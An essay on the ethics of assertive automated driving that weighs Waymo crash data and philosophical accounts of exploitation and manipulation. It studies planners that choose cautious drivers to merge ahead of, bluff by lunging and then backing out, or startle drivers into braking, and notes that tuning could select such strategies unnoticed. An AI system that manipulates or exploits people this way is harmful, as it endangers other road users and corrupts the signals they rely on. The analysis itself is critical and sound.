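Waymo's record doesn't identify cautious people, but it allows a rough test of whether they are safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. In the worst case, every pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist in Waymo's injury crashes was cautious. Even then, cautious people would be worse off around Waymo's cars only if they made up a very small share of those whom human drivers injure. The last column gives the share below which they would be worse off.

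| Injury crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Upper end of Waymo's 95% range | Cautious people worse off only if their share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 14 | 8% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 17 | 14% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 16 | 19% |

If a quarter of the 93 expected crashes involve cautious pedestrians, human drivers would have had about 23 such crashes, compared with at most 7 for Waymo. The evidence therefore supports the defender's reply well for pedestrians and nearly as well for cyclists. The range in the table accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

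Independent data on these groups are much scarcer. Teoh and colleagues counted only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. They estimate a pedestrian crash rate 76% below that of human drivers and a cyclist rate 19% above it. With so few crashes, the true cyclist rate could be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. This neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's later result for cyclists, which covers more than five times the distance and counts only injury crashes.

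Teoh and colleagues also point out that a car can be safer than the average human driver without being safe, since the average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Waymo's low pedestrian figures may be due in large part to its cars giving way. The figures are good evidence that pedestrians are safer around these cars as they have driven so far, but we can't infer much from them about what would happen if the cars began to rely on pedestrians to stop.

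The reply is weaker for drivers who hit a Waymo from behind, the crash to expect when someone brakes too late for a merge. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. If cautious drivers accounted for half of the human drivers' crashes, about 85, and all of Waymo's, they would be slightly worse off around Waymos than around human drivers.

That worst case is very unlikely. In half of the 48 rear-end crashes that Understanding AI examined, the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a traffic light, so it had not just cut in. In another 13 (27% of the 48), the Waymo was moving. If the same proportion held for all 88 crashes, about 24 would have involved a moving Waymo. If cautious drivers had all 24 of those crashes and half of the other 64, they would have had 56, still about a third fewer than the 85 expected among human drivers.

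Crash records can also make a failed merge look like the other driver's mistake. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes reported by all the companies that run automated cars in the United States. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. A car that cuts in too close and gets hit counts as the one struck, so a pushy style would improve this ratio. Jang recognises that abrupt braking could have the same effect but found no sign of it, since the automated cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones. But a car that has just cut in is still moving, so that check would not detect crashes caused by cutting in.

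## When does assertive driving become exploitation?

Assertive driving exploits people only if it takes unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that a chess player takes advantage of his opponent when he attacks a weak point in her defence, but nobody condemns him for it. A car that merges ahead of a careful driver takes advantage of her, but this is exploitation only if the car takes something she had a fair claim to keep.

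### Why agreeing is not enough

Philosophers have written most about exploitation in which the victim agrees and even gains, because it's harder to explain what is wrong with it. In a standard example, a seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She agrees to pay, and she lives. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

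A fair price is hard to define. If it had to split the gains equally, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, because if she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9% of the combined gain from the sale. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead compares the price with what the water would fetch in an imagined competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly thought in 1661 that a merchant could charge the going rate for an anchor, but could not raise the price from £100 to £5,000 just because the captain of a ship in distress would have to pay it.

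Robert Goodin, who puts less weight on prices, defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and thinks it violates a duty to protect vulnerable people. He considers it inappropriate to play for advantage against people who have given up doing so themselves, who are no match for you, who cannot play at all, or whose grave misfortune gives you the upper hand. A driver who always makes room has arguably given up competing for space. A pedestrian is no match for a car, and a small child cannot compete for space at all.

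Goodin applies this duty however the person became vulnerable. Benjamin Ferguson objects in *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) that such a duty creates a moral hazard, because people can then take advantage of whoever has to protect them. If automated cars had to give way to anyone who seemed unable to cope, a driver could get ahead by pretending not to cope. This is a fair worry about people who step in front of a robotaxi because it has to stop, but it applies less to the driver in our merge, whose caution slows her down and makes the road safer for others.

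### What the merging car takes

A driver who yields to an assertive car loses a few seconds, some comfort and a little safety, as well as her say in who goes first. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploiting someone means taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is not wrong by definition but which we find degrading to undergo. That may be why a driver resents losing two seconds to a car that cut in more than losing two seconds to a red light.

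A car can also benefit from another driver's caution without exploiting it at her expense. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* entry borrows an example from Joel Feinberg, in which one driver gets through dense fog by following another's taillights. He uses her careful driving without leaving her worse off. An automated car could likewise choose to follow people who brake early and smoothly.

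A driver who sees an indicator and slows to make room consents to the merge, giving up her priority as people do all day. If the car moves across first, her braking is very little evidence of consent. In the example of the lost hiker, the seller's offer improved her situation because she was already lost when he arrived. Here the car created the driver's problem, so braking leaves her better off only compared with a crash that the car made possible.

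She might still gain from such cars overall. Suppose they save her 60 seconds a week by keeping traffic moving, but delay her by 20 seconds by merging ahead of her. She comes out 40 seconds ahead. If the company could have spread the merges across all drivers, so that they delayed her by only 5 seconds, then she has lost 15 seconds a week for being careful and, like the hiker, has a complaint even though she gains overall.

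A company could defend a pushy robotaxi fleet by arguing that it has no duty to run robotaxis at all, so running the fleet can't be worse than staying out of the city if people are better off with it. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and they usually discuss it with cases such as a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster, when he could have stayed at home and helped nobody. The claim covers only dealings that both sides agree to and that harm no outsiders. A driver who brakes for a merging robotaxi may never have agreed to anything, and the van behind her may hit her. Even when those conditions hold, most people who study exploitation doubt the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

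### Worse off than what?

Sun and colleagues had to choose a baseline to write the courtesy term for their planner. The term penalises the car by

max{0, C(actual) − C(alternative)},

where C(actual) is the human driver's cost, such as delay and discomfort, under the car's plan, and C(alternative) is the lowest cost she could have had in some other situation. The car gets no credit for leaving her better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They tried three alternatives:

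- The car is absent, and she drives as she likes.
- The car helps, driving entirely for her benefit.
- The car carries on as before, for example by holding its speed, and she does the best she can around it.

In their lane change and left turn, the choice made no difference, because she would have driven on at her own speed in every alternative. It mattered when she was turning right and the automated car was coming from her left and going straight. She could turn at once if the car were absent or helping, but would have to slow down if it carried on.

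Some invented numbers show how the choice changes the car's decision. Suppose her penalty is 1 if she turns at once and 4 if she slows for the car, and the car's penalty is 2 if it slows for her. The courtesy term has a weight of 1, and the car picks the option with the lower total penalty.

| Baseline | Her cost in the baseline | Car's total if it goes first | Car's total if it yields | Result |
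|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 1 | 3 | 2 | It yields |
| Car helping | 1 | 3 | 2 | It yields |
| Car carrying on | 4 | 0 | 2 | It goes first |

The simulated car behaved the same way, slowing to let her turn under the first two baselines and going first under the third. So whether going first imposes on her depends on the baseline, even though the road, the cars and her preferences are identical.

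The car probably has right of way in this case, because traffic already on a road usually has priority over someone turning onto it. The first two baselines therefore require the car to give up that priority. Sun and colleagues concede that comparing the car with an empty road is very generous to the human, and that a passenger's needs should also count.

The third baseline has the opposite fault, because whatever the car is already doing counts as normal. In their simulation, the planner replans ten times a second. Once the car has started edging into her lane, the planner compares its options with continuing to edge in, so finishing the merge carries little or no penalty, even if it imposes on her.

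A car that is courteous to one driver can also burden another. In another scenario from Sun and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the automated car's lane, a human driver is approaching from the other direction, and a third car waits behind. The courtesy term covered only the approaching driver, and when it was weighted heavily enough, the automated car reversed to hold the third car back until she had passed. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult when many people are around.

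To decide whether the car exploits her, we need to compare her situation with how she would have fared under fair treatment, and none of these baselines is a standard of fairness. Dietrich and Weisswange, of the Honda Research Institute Europe, try to build such a standard into the car. They propose that it should distribute "operational possibilities" justly among everyone in traffic, considering their safety, utility and comfort, and they demonstrated the idea on a partially automated prototype. This is the right kind of standard, but people disagree about which distribution is just, as they do about crash risk.

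### Where to draw the line

Right of way is the most obvious place to draw the line between assertive driving and exploitation, because the rules are public and nobody has to guess what a driver was thinking. Mobileye, which makes driving software, uses the rule that right of way is given and not aggressively taken, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024). *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* points out that a car following this rule invites people to cut it off, although its planner can still choose the most aggressive route the safety rules permit. Right of way also doesn't settle every encounter, since two cars may reach a stop at the same moment, or a driver with priority may want to give it away.

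How hard the other driver must brake is easier to measure, and Arbabi and colleagues penalise braking at 4 metres per second squared or more. This threshold separates dangerous merges from merely rude ones, but it doesn't measure fairness. A fleet could exploit a commuter by making her lift off the accelerator twenty times every morning, without making her brake hard. And a driver who pulls out because he didn't see her may force an emergency stop without exploiting her.

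It also matters whether the car could still abandon the merge. While it can, the merge is in effect a request for space, which the other driver can refuse by holding her speed. Past that point, she has to brake or crash. A car that can still back out is much safer, but it can still exploit someone who never refuses. It may also have been bluffing, which is a separate complaint.

Following Locke's anchor example, we can compare how the car treats cautious and bold drivers. If it demands more from the cautious driver because she will give it, it resembles the merchant who raises the price for a ship in distress. But equal treatment isn't always better. A car that forces its way in front of everybody treats drivers equally, yet it is worse than one that goes ahead only of attentive drivers, partly to protect the distracted ones. A better test is whether the cautious driver would have fared better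 if the car had not recognised her as cautious. In the earlier example of the yielding threshold, she would have, because the planner that couldn't tell drivers apart waited for everybody.

A final test is whether traffic would still work if everyone drove like this. Stuart White, writing about basic income, argues that it is unfair to enjoy the benefits of a cooperative scheme without being willing to bear a proportionate share of its burdens. Drivers who brake for one another take part in such a scheme, and a car does its share if it yields about as often as others yield to it. A car that relies on everyone else to brake is a free rider, and traffic would stop working if every car did the same, because none would yield.

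Complete deference does not work either. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, a simulated car that gave its own goals no weight steered towards its target lane, turned back, and then moved about seemingly at random. Both the car and the human driver more often failed to complete their manoeuvres. The car's behaviour may have confused the human, who had no reason to expect it to ignore its own goals.

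Two of these lines, combined, come close to the idea of unfair advantage. A car exploits someone when it takes a turn or a space that was hers by law or traffic custom, and does so because she is careful. How serious the wrong is depends on how hard she has to brake and whether the car could still stop.

### Five manoeuvres

The table gives typical answers for five manoeuvres. The details of a particular encounter could change any of them.

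| Manoeuvre | Who has priority? | Effect on the other person | Could the car still stop? | Same to someone bold? | If everyone did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inching forward at a four-way stop | Often unclear | A short wait | Yes | Probably | Works if people take turns |
| Merging in a slow queue | Usually the driver in the lane | Gentle braking | Yes | Less often | Works if cars alternate |
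| Turning left across traffic | The oncoming driver | Possibly hard braking | Not once it is in her path | Less often | Fails |
| Creeping towards people in a crosswalk | The pedestrian | They stop or hurry | Yes | Less often | Crosswalks lose their purpose |
| Blocking lanes to move a driver | The driver in the lane | Braking or a lane change | Usually | Yes | Fails |

Inching forward is the easiest to defend. *Some places have driving so chaotic that robots face a challenge* describes it as a middle course between always yielding and causing a crash, in which a driver edges out to show that he is about to take his turn. If the car arrived first, it already had the right to go. If nobody knows who arrived first, inching forward is a proposal to go first, and the other driver loses almost nothing by refusing. It becomes exploitation if the car learns to start out of turn whenever the driver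 opposite looks hesitant.

Merging in a slow queue also looks fair. Each driver who makes room loses roughly a car's length, and has probably received the same favour on another day. The Waymo that drew nasty looks in Los Angeles was rude at worst. But a careful driver tends to leave the longest gap, so a planner that looks for the best gap will choose her even with no information about her character, and so will the next planner. If four automated cars in a row merge ahead of her while the drivers around her let in none, she is doing their share of the yielding as well as her own.

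In a left turn across traffic, the oncoming driver normally has priority and may be travelling fast. Once the turning car is in her path, it can't give her space back by stopping. A planner that turns because it predicts this particular driver will brake is exploiting her on almost any account. One that would turn in front of anyone is reckless, which is worse. Heavy traffic may never leave a gap, but a car can still claim a place in the middle of the intersection without entering the oncoming driver's path, as Sun and colleagues' courteous car did.

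Creeping towards people in a crosswalk is the clearest case of exploitation, even though it happens at walking pace. Pedestrians generally have priority there, and they give it up for fear of being hurt. Even if the car is certain to stop, an old man on the kerb doesn't know that, so he waits, while someone bolder walks out and makes the car wait. A steady stream of pedestrians can hold the car up for minutes, and it could reasonably roll into a part of the crossing that nobody is using or about to use. Moving towards a person to make her stop is different, because she has priority in that space.

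Blocking a lane is harder to classify. The 2016 car straddled two lanes to move a driver into a third. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car first tests how fast the human driver wants to go. If she wants to go faster than a cutoff, for instance 23 metres per second, the car heads for the widest gap in the inner lane and slows down in front of her, and she changes lanes. This car targets only fast drivers, so it isn't taking advantage of caution. The driver may even be glad if she ends up in a faster lane.

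Exploitation also requires that the exploiter benefit. If a car blocks a driver only because a researcher wanted to see whether it could make her change course, it has interfered with her driving without exploiting her. If it blocks her to clear the lane for itself or for other cars in the fleet, they benefit from her detour, and the charge of exploitation becomes plausible.

### When people do the same thing

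Human drivers nudge and squeeze in every day, and we seldom call it exploitation, so a defender of assertive cars can fairly ask for the same tolerance. A robotaxi passenger has as good a claim to a turn as a human driver. The bridge experiment showed that people push timid cars aside, and LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes research in which people reported little guilt about letting down a cooperative machine. A timid car could therefore leave its passengers open to exploitation.

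However, a car can be courteous without being timid. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compared three ways for a simulated car to merge into a roundabout. The car programmed to consider only its effect on the other vehicle was the safest and most efficient. It sped up when it was already ahead, to leave the other vehicle more room, and gave way when it was level or behind. Both cars in this test were automated, so we can't conclude that people would have responded as well. But the result suggests that a company can avoid some of the drawbacks of passive driving without making its cars drive selfishly.

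A fleet is also more consistent than pushy human drivers. Human drivers vary, so a cautious driver meets some who cut in and others who wave her through. Cars in a fleet run the same software and will tend to treat her the same way each time. If each merge delays somebody by two seconds, a million merges a day add up to about 23 days of delay for other people. That total doesn't make the merges unfair, because the passengers' time savings add up too. The merges become unfair if the same careful people keep losing the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls exploitation structural when the rules of a system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense, even if nobody has planned it. That definition describes such a pattern better than a complaint about any one merge would.

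The company profits from the time its cars save. Profit alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since a shop that sells a hungry person a sandwich at a normal price has not wronged her. But the company chose the software that made other drivers brake, and those drivers receive no share of the money. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms owe other road users a fair distribution of risk as well as fewer injuries, and the same reasoning seems to apply to delay. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when nobody is on board. When an empty robotaxi is driving to its next customer, only the company's interest, and perhaps that customer's wait, weighs against the other driver's delay.

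Companies can also learn more easily than individual drivers whether they are treating others unfairly. Ferguson thinks that a person exploits another only if he gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that his gain wrongs her. Ferguson added the second condition because unfair dealings are so common that people often can't tell which side got too much. An impatient driver usually can't tell, because he doesn't know whether the woman he cut in front of has already made room for ten other people that day. A company can check its cars' recordings to see whether the cars take more from careful drivers than from bold ones. If it never checks, it can't easily use ignorance as an excuse.

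Fear and embarrassment also restrain people who push in. A driver who forces his way into a lane may get hurt, and he may have to sit at the next red light beside the person he cut off. Software feels neither emotion, but it has the advantage of not losing its temper or driving worse after an argument at home. The company behind it can also still lose customers or its permit. But a glare or a blast of the horn, which might make a human driver reconsider, has no effect on the car unless an engineer has designed it to respond.

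## Can a car's movement manipulate a driver?

Manipulation depends on how a car gets a driver to act, whereas exploitation depends on what it takes from her. A car that openly forces its way into her lane may exploit her without manipulating her. If a car tricked her into using a gap she would otherwise have missed, it would have manipulated her even though she got home sooner.

Drivers infer what a car will do next from its position, speed, lights and horn, so its movement can mislead or pressure them. A car can influence drivers only through these signals, whereas most philosophical examples of manipulation involve flattery, nagging, guilt or lies.

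### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) defines it as influence that someone chooses because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to act.

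The table applies these accounts to an open merge, in which the car indicates, moves across in plain view and will complete the manoeuvre.

| Account | Influence is manipulative if | Is the open merge manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without engaging the person's reasoning | No |
| Trickery | It induces a false belief, an unfitting emotion or another faulty mental state | No |
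| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, but not so costly as to be coercion | To some degree |
| Hidden influence | She isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware | Mostly not |
| Indifference | The manipulator chooses it for its effect, whether or not it reveals a reason | Probably, if the planner is selfish |

### Braking for a good reason

In the open merge, the driver sees a car moving into her lane, concludes that they will collide unless she slows down, and brakes. Her belief is true, her alarm fits the danger, and she is paying attention to the right thing. The philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, but the driver's meet those standards. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, but the driver has a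 good reason to brake and acts on it.

The car created that reason by moving, and some philosophers count changing a person's situation as manipulation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. The man tricked the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to admit him by changing what she had to do.

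The driver in the open merge is in the psychiatrist's position. If we call that manipulation, the open merge counts too, but the word then covers any clever use of rules or circumstances. The complaint that the car had no right to change her situation is then about unfair advantage.

Susser and colleagues' account raises a different doubt, because part of the influence may be hidden. The driver can see the car move, but she may not know that it let two bolder drivers pass and chose her because she leaves long gaps. If she knew, she would still have to brake this time, but she might drive differently next month, so the secrecy helps the car mainly over repeated encounters.

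The pressure account fits the merge better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but refusing is awkward. A driver in a slow queue is in much the same position when a car noses in front of her.

Rudinow adds that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. A car that pushes in front of everyone would not meet this condition, but a planner that selects drivers who give in might. Caution is good judgement when a driver brakes to avoid a real collision, but less clearly so when she gives way to every nudge because other drivers frighten her. A response model trained on recorded braking can predict that both drivers will slow down without distinguishing between them.

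Klenk's account of manipulation counts most strongly against influence-aware planners. He compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He first called the manipulator careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because carelessness suggested someone lazy rather than scheming. The 2016 Berkeley planner fits this account because it plans how to influence the other driver, but its reward gives no weight to whether she understands why she should brake. It would therefore confuse her if that worked better than giving her a clear reason to brake.

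But the same is true when that planner backs up to let someone cross a junction. A definition that makes this manipulative covers nearly all software that optimises over people's behaviour, so we can't use it to identify which manoeuvres to worry about. It does suggest improving the design by rewarding the planner for giving other drivers clear, early notice, even when they would have braked without it.

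Influence is unavoidable on a busy road, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. Defenders sometimes argue that planning for unavoidable influence can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, with the example of a man on a packed subway train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example doesn't show that every deliberate use of influence is wrong.

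### A car that would have stopped

Suppose the car moves towards her lane as if it won't stop, although it will back out if she holds her speed. She brakes because she thinks it might hit her. This bluff is manipulative on most of the accounts in the table. She can see the movement, but it hides the fact that matters most to her decision, which is that the car would back out.

A planner can gain a lot by bluffing. In the earlier example, the car gained 4 by going first and lost 36 on average if the driver didn't yield. Suppose it can always back out in time and loses only 1 when it does. The yielding threshold then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the car has a reason to lunge even at a driver who yields 60% of the time, with an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = +2. Better brakes and faster reactions therefore make bluffing more attractive.

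A planner could arrive at the bluff without anyone programming it if its training data showed that people yield to fast approaches, its objective penalised collisions heavily, and it lost almost nothing by abandoning a merge.

The bluff can work even if she thinks the car probably won't keep coming. Suppose that braking is a loss of 3 to her, as before, and a collision is a loss of 3,000. She should then brake if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the car will keep coming.

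Sagheb and colleagues' unpredictable planner (2022) kept its influence by keeping the driver in doubt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes deception as intending to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Doubt doesn't quite meet that description, because it isn't a false belief. But it still stops the driver from judging her reasons properly, so causing it counts as manipulation on Renzo's account.

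An honest request for space can look much like a bluff, because in both cases the car backs out if the other driver refuses. The philosopher Alan Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it has its intended effect only because the person is unaware of how it works. On this view, the car has made a request if she would still slow down knowing that it will back out, perhaps to be polite. If she would carry on once she knew, the car has bluffed her. Engineers could test a planner the same way, by giving it a response model of a driver who knows that the car always backs out and checking whether the car still lunges.

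The comparison to bluffing is harder to apply when people misread the car. A robotaxi that reliably stops may edge forward because it is its turn, and a pedestrian may wait because she has learned from human drivers that cars don't always stop. Her mistake helps the car, but the car isn't bluffing if it would have moved the same way anyway. It is bluffing if its planner chose a faster approach because people make that mistake.

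The company could correct the mistake by telling everyone that its cars always stop, but Millard-Ball predicts that people would then find it easier to step out in front of them. The company therefore has an understandable reason to leave people uncertain. That reason doesn't justify making the cars look more dangerous than they are. A car can instead protect its turn by going promptly when it has priority.

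Misdirection is sometimes acceptable. A footballer can fairly feint to the left because his opponent agreed to play and can do the same to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives trickery in games as a case where the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply. Other drivers haven't agreed to a contest, and they use a car's movements to avoid being killed. If they learn that a car lunging towards their lane usually stops, some won't slow down for one that can't stop.

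### Brake or crash

Once a merging car has moved too far across to stop, the driver behind can only brake or crash. If she can brake in time, that is her only sensible choice. Susser and colleagues define coercion as limiting someone's options so that the only rational one is what the coercer wants. By that definition, the merge is coercive even if she has no false belief about what the car will do.

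Coercion usually involves a threat, though, and a threat gives its target time to decide. In the game of chicken, a player can throw his steering wheel out of the window where his opponent can see it. The opponent then knows they will crash unless he swerves, so he chooses to swerve. A car that visibly commits to a merge from a long way back gives the other driver a similar choice. If it commits only an instant before she has to brake, it endangers her, and she has to prevent the crash without time to weigh anything.

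Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. They think manipulation probably requires the person to be unaware of some part of the influence. By these definitions, a car coerces a driver whenever she grudgingly slows down to let it into a queue, which seems much too strong.

If we give up that scheme, open manipulation becomes hard to tell apart from coercion. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks this difficulty is real but that we have to face it, because manipulation clearly can happen in the open. For example, you can know that your mother is making you feel guilty and still visit her out of guilt.

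Coercion can also be distinguished from milder pressure by how hard the pressure is to resist. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver count an incentive as coercive only if it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. In a queue moving at walking pace, the driver can hold her speed and the car will stop a metre away, so its manoeuvre may be only mild pressure. At 108 kilometres per hour, with the car already half across the lane line, nobody could reasonably expect her to hold her speed, so the same manoeuvre can be coercive.

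A car that bluffs at high speed combines pressure with deception. The bluff works by making the other driver believe she must brake or crash, when she could actually carry on without crashing. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes manipulation as partly coercion and partly deception. That isn't true of every kind, since a lie need not involve pressure, but it describes the bluffing car well.

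### Startling a driver

Suppose a car swerves sharply towards the lane line, and a nearby driver takes her foot off the accelerator before she has time to think. This is the most literal way for a car to bypass her reasoning. On Noggle's account, the swerve is also trickery if it frightened her more than the danger warranted.

The other accounts give less obvious answers. She knows at once that the car made her jump, so the influence isn't hidden for long, although it worked before she could notice it. On Renzo's account, manipulation uses the victim's ability to act for reasons. A reflex doesn't use that ability, so startling her is closer to pushing her foot off the pedal, though it may be no less wrong than manipulation.

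Fast braking isn't always a reflex in this sense. An experienced driver brakes for a car in her path without deliberating, but she is still responding to reasons, and she would stand by the decision if asked. If every response faster than conscious thought counted as manipulated, most driving would too. A better sign of manipulation is that she would have acted differently with another second to think.

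Startling someone isn't always objectionable either. A sudden blast of the horn may bypass a driver's reasoning and stop her from drifting into a lorry, and most people would be grateful. It is objectionable to alarm her more than the danger justifies in order to get past her.

Nothing published about the planners described so far suggests that engineers designed them to startle people. But a response model that predicts only a driver's path and speed doesn't distinguish a flinch from a considered decision to slow down. If abrupt movements make people slow down sooner, an optimiser could end up selecting them. A penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, would discourage this. Planners often include such a penalty for passenger comfort, and it may protect other drivers too.

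### Scoring three planners

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes for judging whether an AI system manipulates people: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on one definition of manipulation.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward. AI researchers study a formal version of this, called a control incentive. An automated car rewarded for progress gains when the driver beside it brakes, whichever planner it uses. But a predict-and-avoid planner treats the driver's path as fixed, so it can't look for ways to change it. Carroll and colleagues describe something similar as a safety measure, in which designers hide an incentive by having the system plan as if its actions had no effect on people.

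Their notion of intent is functional, meaning that it depends on how a system works and requires no mind. A system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing so affects an objective. They cite four conditions that Ashton, one of the paper's authors, proposed for a system to intend a result:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe whether the result occurs.
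- It foresees that its action will cause the result.
- The result benefits it.

An influence-aware planner meets all four conditions when it merges ahead of a driver and the merge depends on her braking. It could have merged behind her, its sensors show whether she slows, its response model predicts that she will, and merging ahead raises its reward. In this sense it intends her to brake, as a chess program intends to take a bishop. A predict-and-avoid car may also benefit if she brakes because she is nervous, but its planner didn't predict that the car's movement would make her slow down.

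Intent also shows in how a system adapts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence over people, the influence probably comes from planning. Suppose drivers began to respond only to cars that indicated early. An influence-aware planner with an updated response model would start indicating early, because that now gets people to brake. This test is useful when outsiders can't inspect the company's software.

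Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, but they can't say which facts the person must be unaware of. This matters for driving because a driver may see the merge clearly but know nothing about the model that predicted her response. Asking drivers whether a car influenced them is unreliable, because people tend to say yes to such questions.

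They cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This definition needs a baseline, as Sun and colleagues' courtesy term did, and the choice of baseline affects the answer. The table below compares each merge with one in which the driver keeps her speed.

| Axis | Predict-and-avoid planner | Influence-aware planner, open merge | Bluffing planner |
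|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to make her brake | Present, but hidden from the planner | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Low | Low for the movement, high for why it chose her | High, because she doesn't know it would stop |
| Harm | Usually little | Delay and some risk | Delay, some risk and less reliable signals from other cars |

Only the bluffing planner clearly meets all four criteria. How the influence-aware planner scores depends on whether choosing a driver for their caution, without their knowledge, counts as covert influence. If it doesn't, the open merge is planned and possibly unfair, but not manipulative.

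The predict-and-avoid planner's low score for intent could also be misleading. Engineers might try twenty versions of its settings and keep the one with the shortest trips, without noticing that the trips are short because people brake for the car. Carroll and colleagues raise the same possibility for recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies even if no single version plans for them. In that case, the intent, or at least the negligence, would be in how the company develops its cars.

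Attributing intent to a planner doesn't excuse the people who built it, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers stay responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which is to call a system manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This definition fits cars that have learned to bluff by lunging at drivers and then backing out. The company's engineers may never have wanted that behavior, but they could have checked how often it happened.

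### Calming a tailgater

So far the car has been trying to get ahead. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an automated car a more public-spirited aim. In the paper's simulation, the car drives in a single lane between another vehicle in front and an aggressive human driver close behind. The controller can change only its own car's speed, and it does so to try to make the human driver leave more room, keep his speed down, and brake and accelerate more gently.

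They adapted the method from work on robot dogs that herd sheep. Let h be the tailgater's following distance minus the minimum that the controller will accept, so that h is negative when he is too close. In its simplest form, the controller has to satisfy

rate of change of h + kh ≥ 0,

where k is a positive number that sets how quickly it corrects him. If he is 5 metres too close and k is 0.2 per second, the gap has to grow by at least 1 metre per second. When he is only 1 metre too close, 0.2 metres per second is enough. The controller uses a model of how he follows other cars to work out what speeds will produce that change. The full version also uses higher rates of change, because the car controls its acceleration and can't set the gap directly.

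Chari and colleagues ran 100 one-minute trials, with random variation in the tailgater's driving. The tailgater's average jerk, which they used as a measure of aggression, was lower than when the automated car drove normally (t = 2.368, p < 0.01). The t value implies a small average reduction, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences between paired trials. The p-value is below 0.01 only in a one-sided test, which checks for a change in one direction, and would be about 0.02 in a two-sided test.

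A larger limitation is that the tailgater was simulated with a formula, which didn't allow for him getting angry when the car ahead changed speed or swerving onto the verge to get past. A real tailgater might do either, so the result shows that the method works on a driver who behaves as modelled, but not that it calms real people down.

If the controller slowed a tailgater, the car would have made him drive in a way he didn't choose, using a method developed for sheep. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism, and the controller was built to do something close to that. Still, the tailgater can see the car in front and slows down to avoid hitting it. On most of the accounts, this is no more manipulative than the open merge.

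The good purpose matters more to whether the influence is justified than to whether it is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He probably did the right thing overall, but an honest way to help her would have been better. The tailgater has a weaker complaint than she does, because his driving endangers others and the people in front of him have a strong claim to a safe gap.

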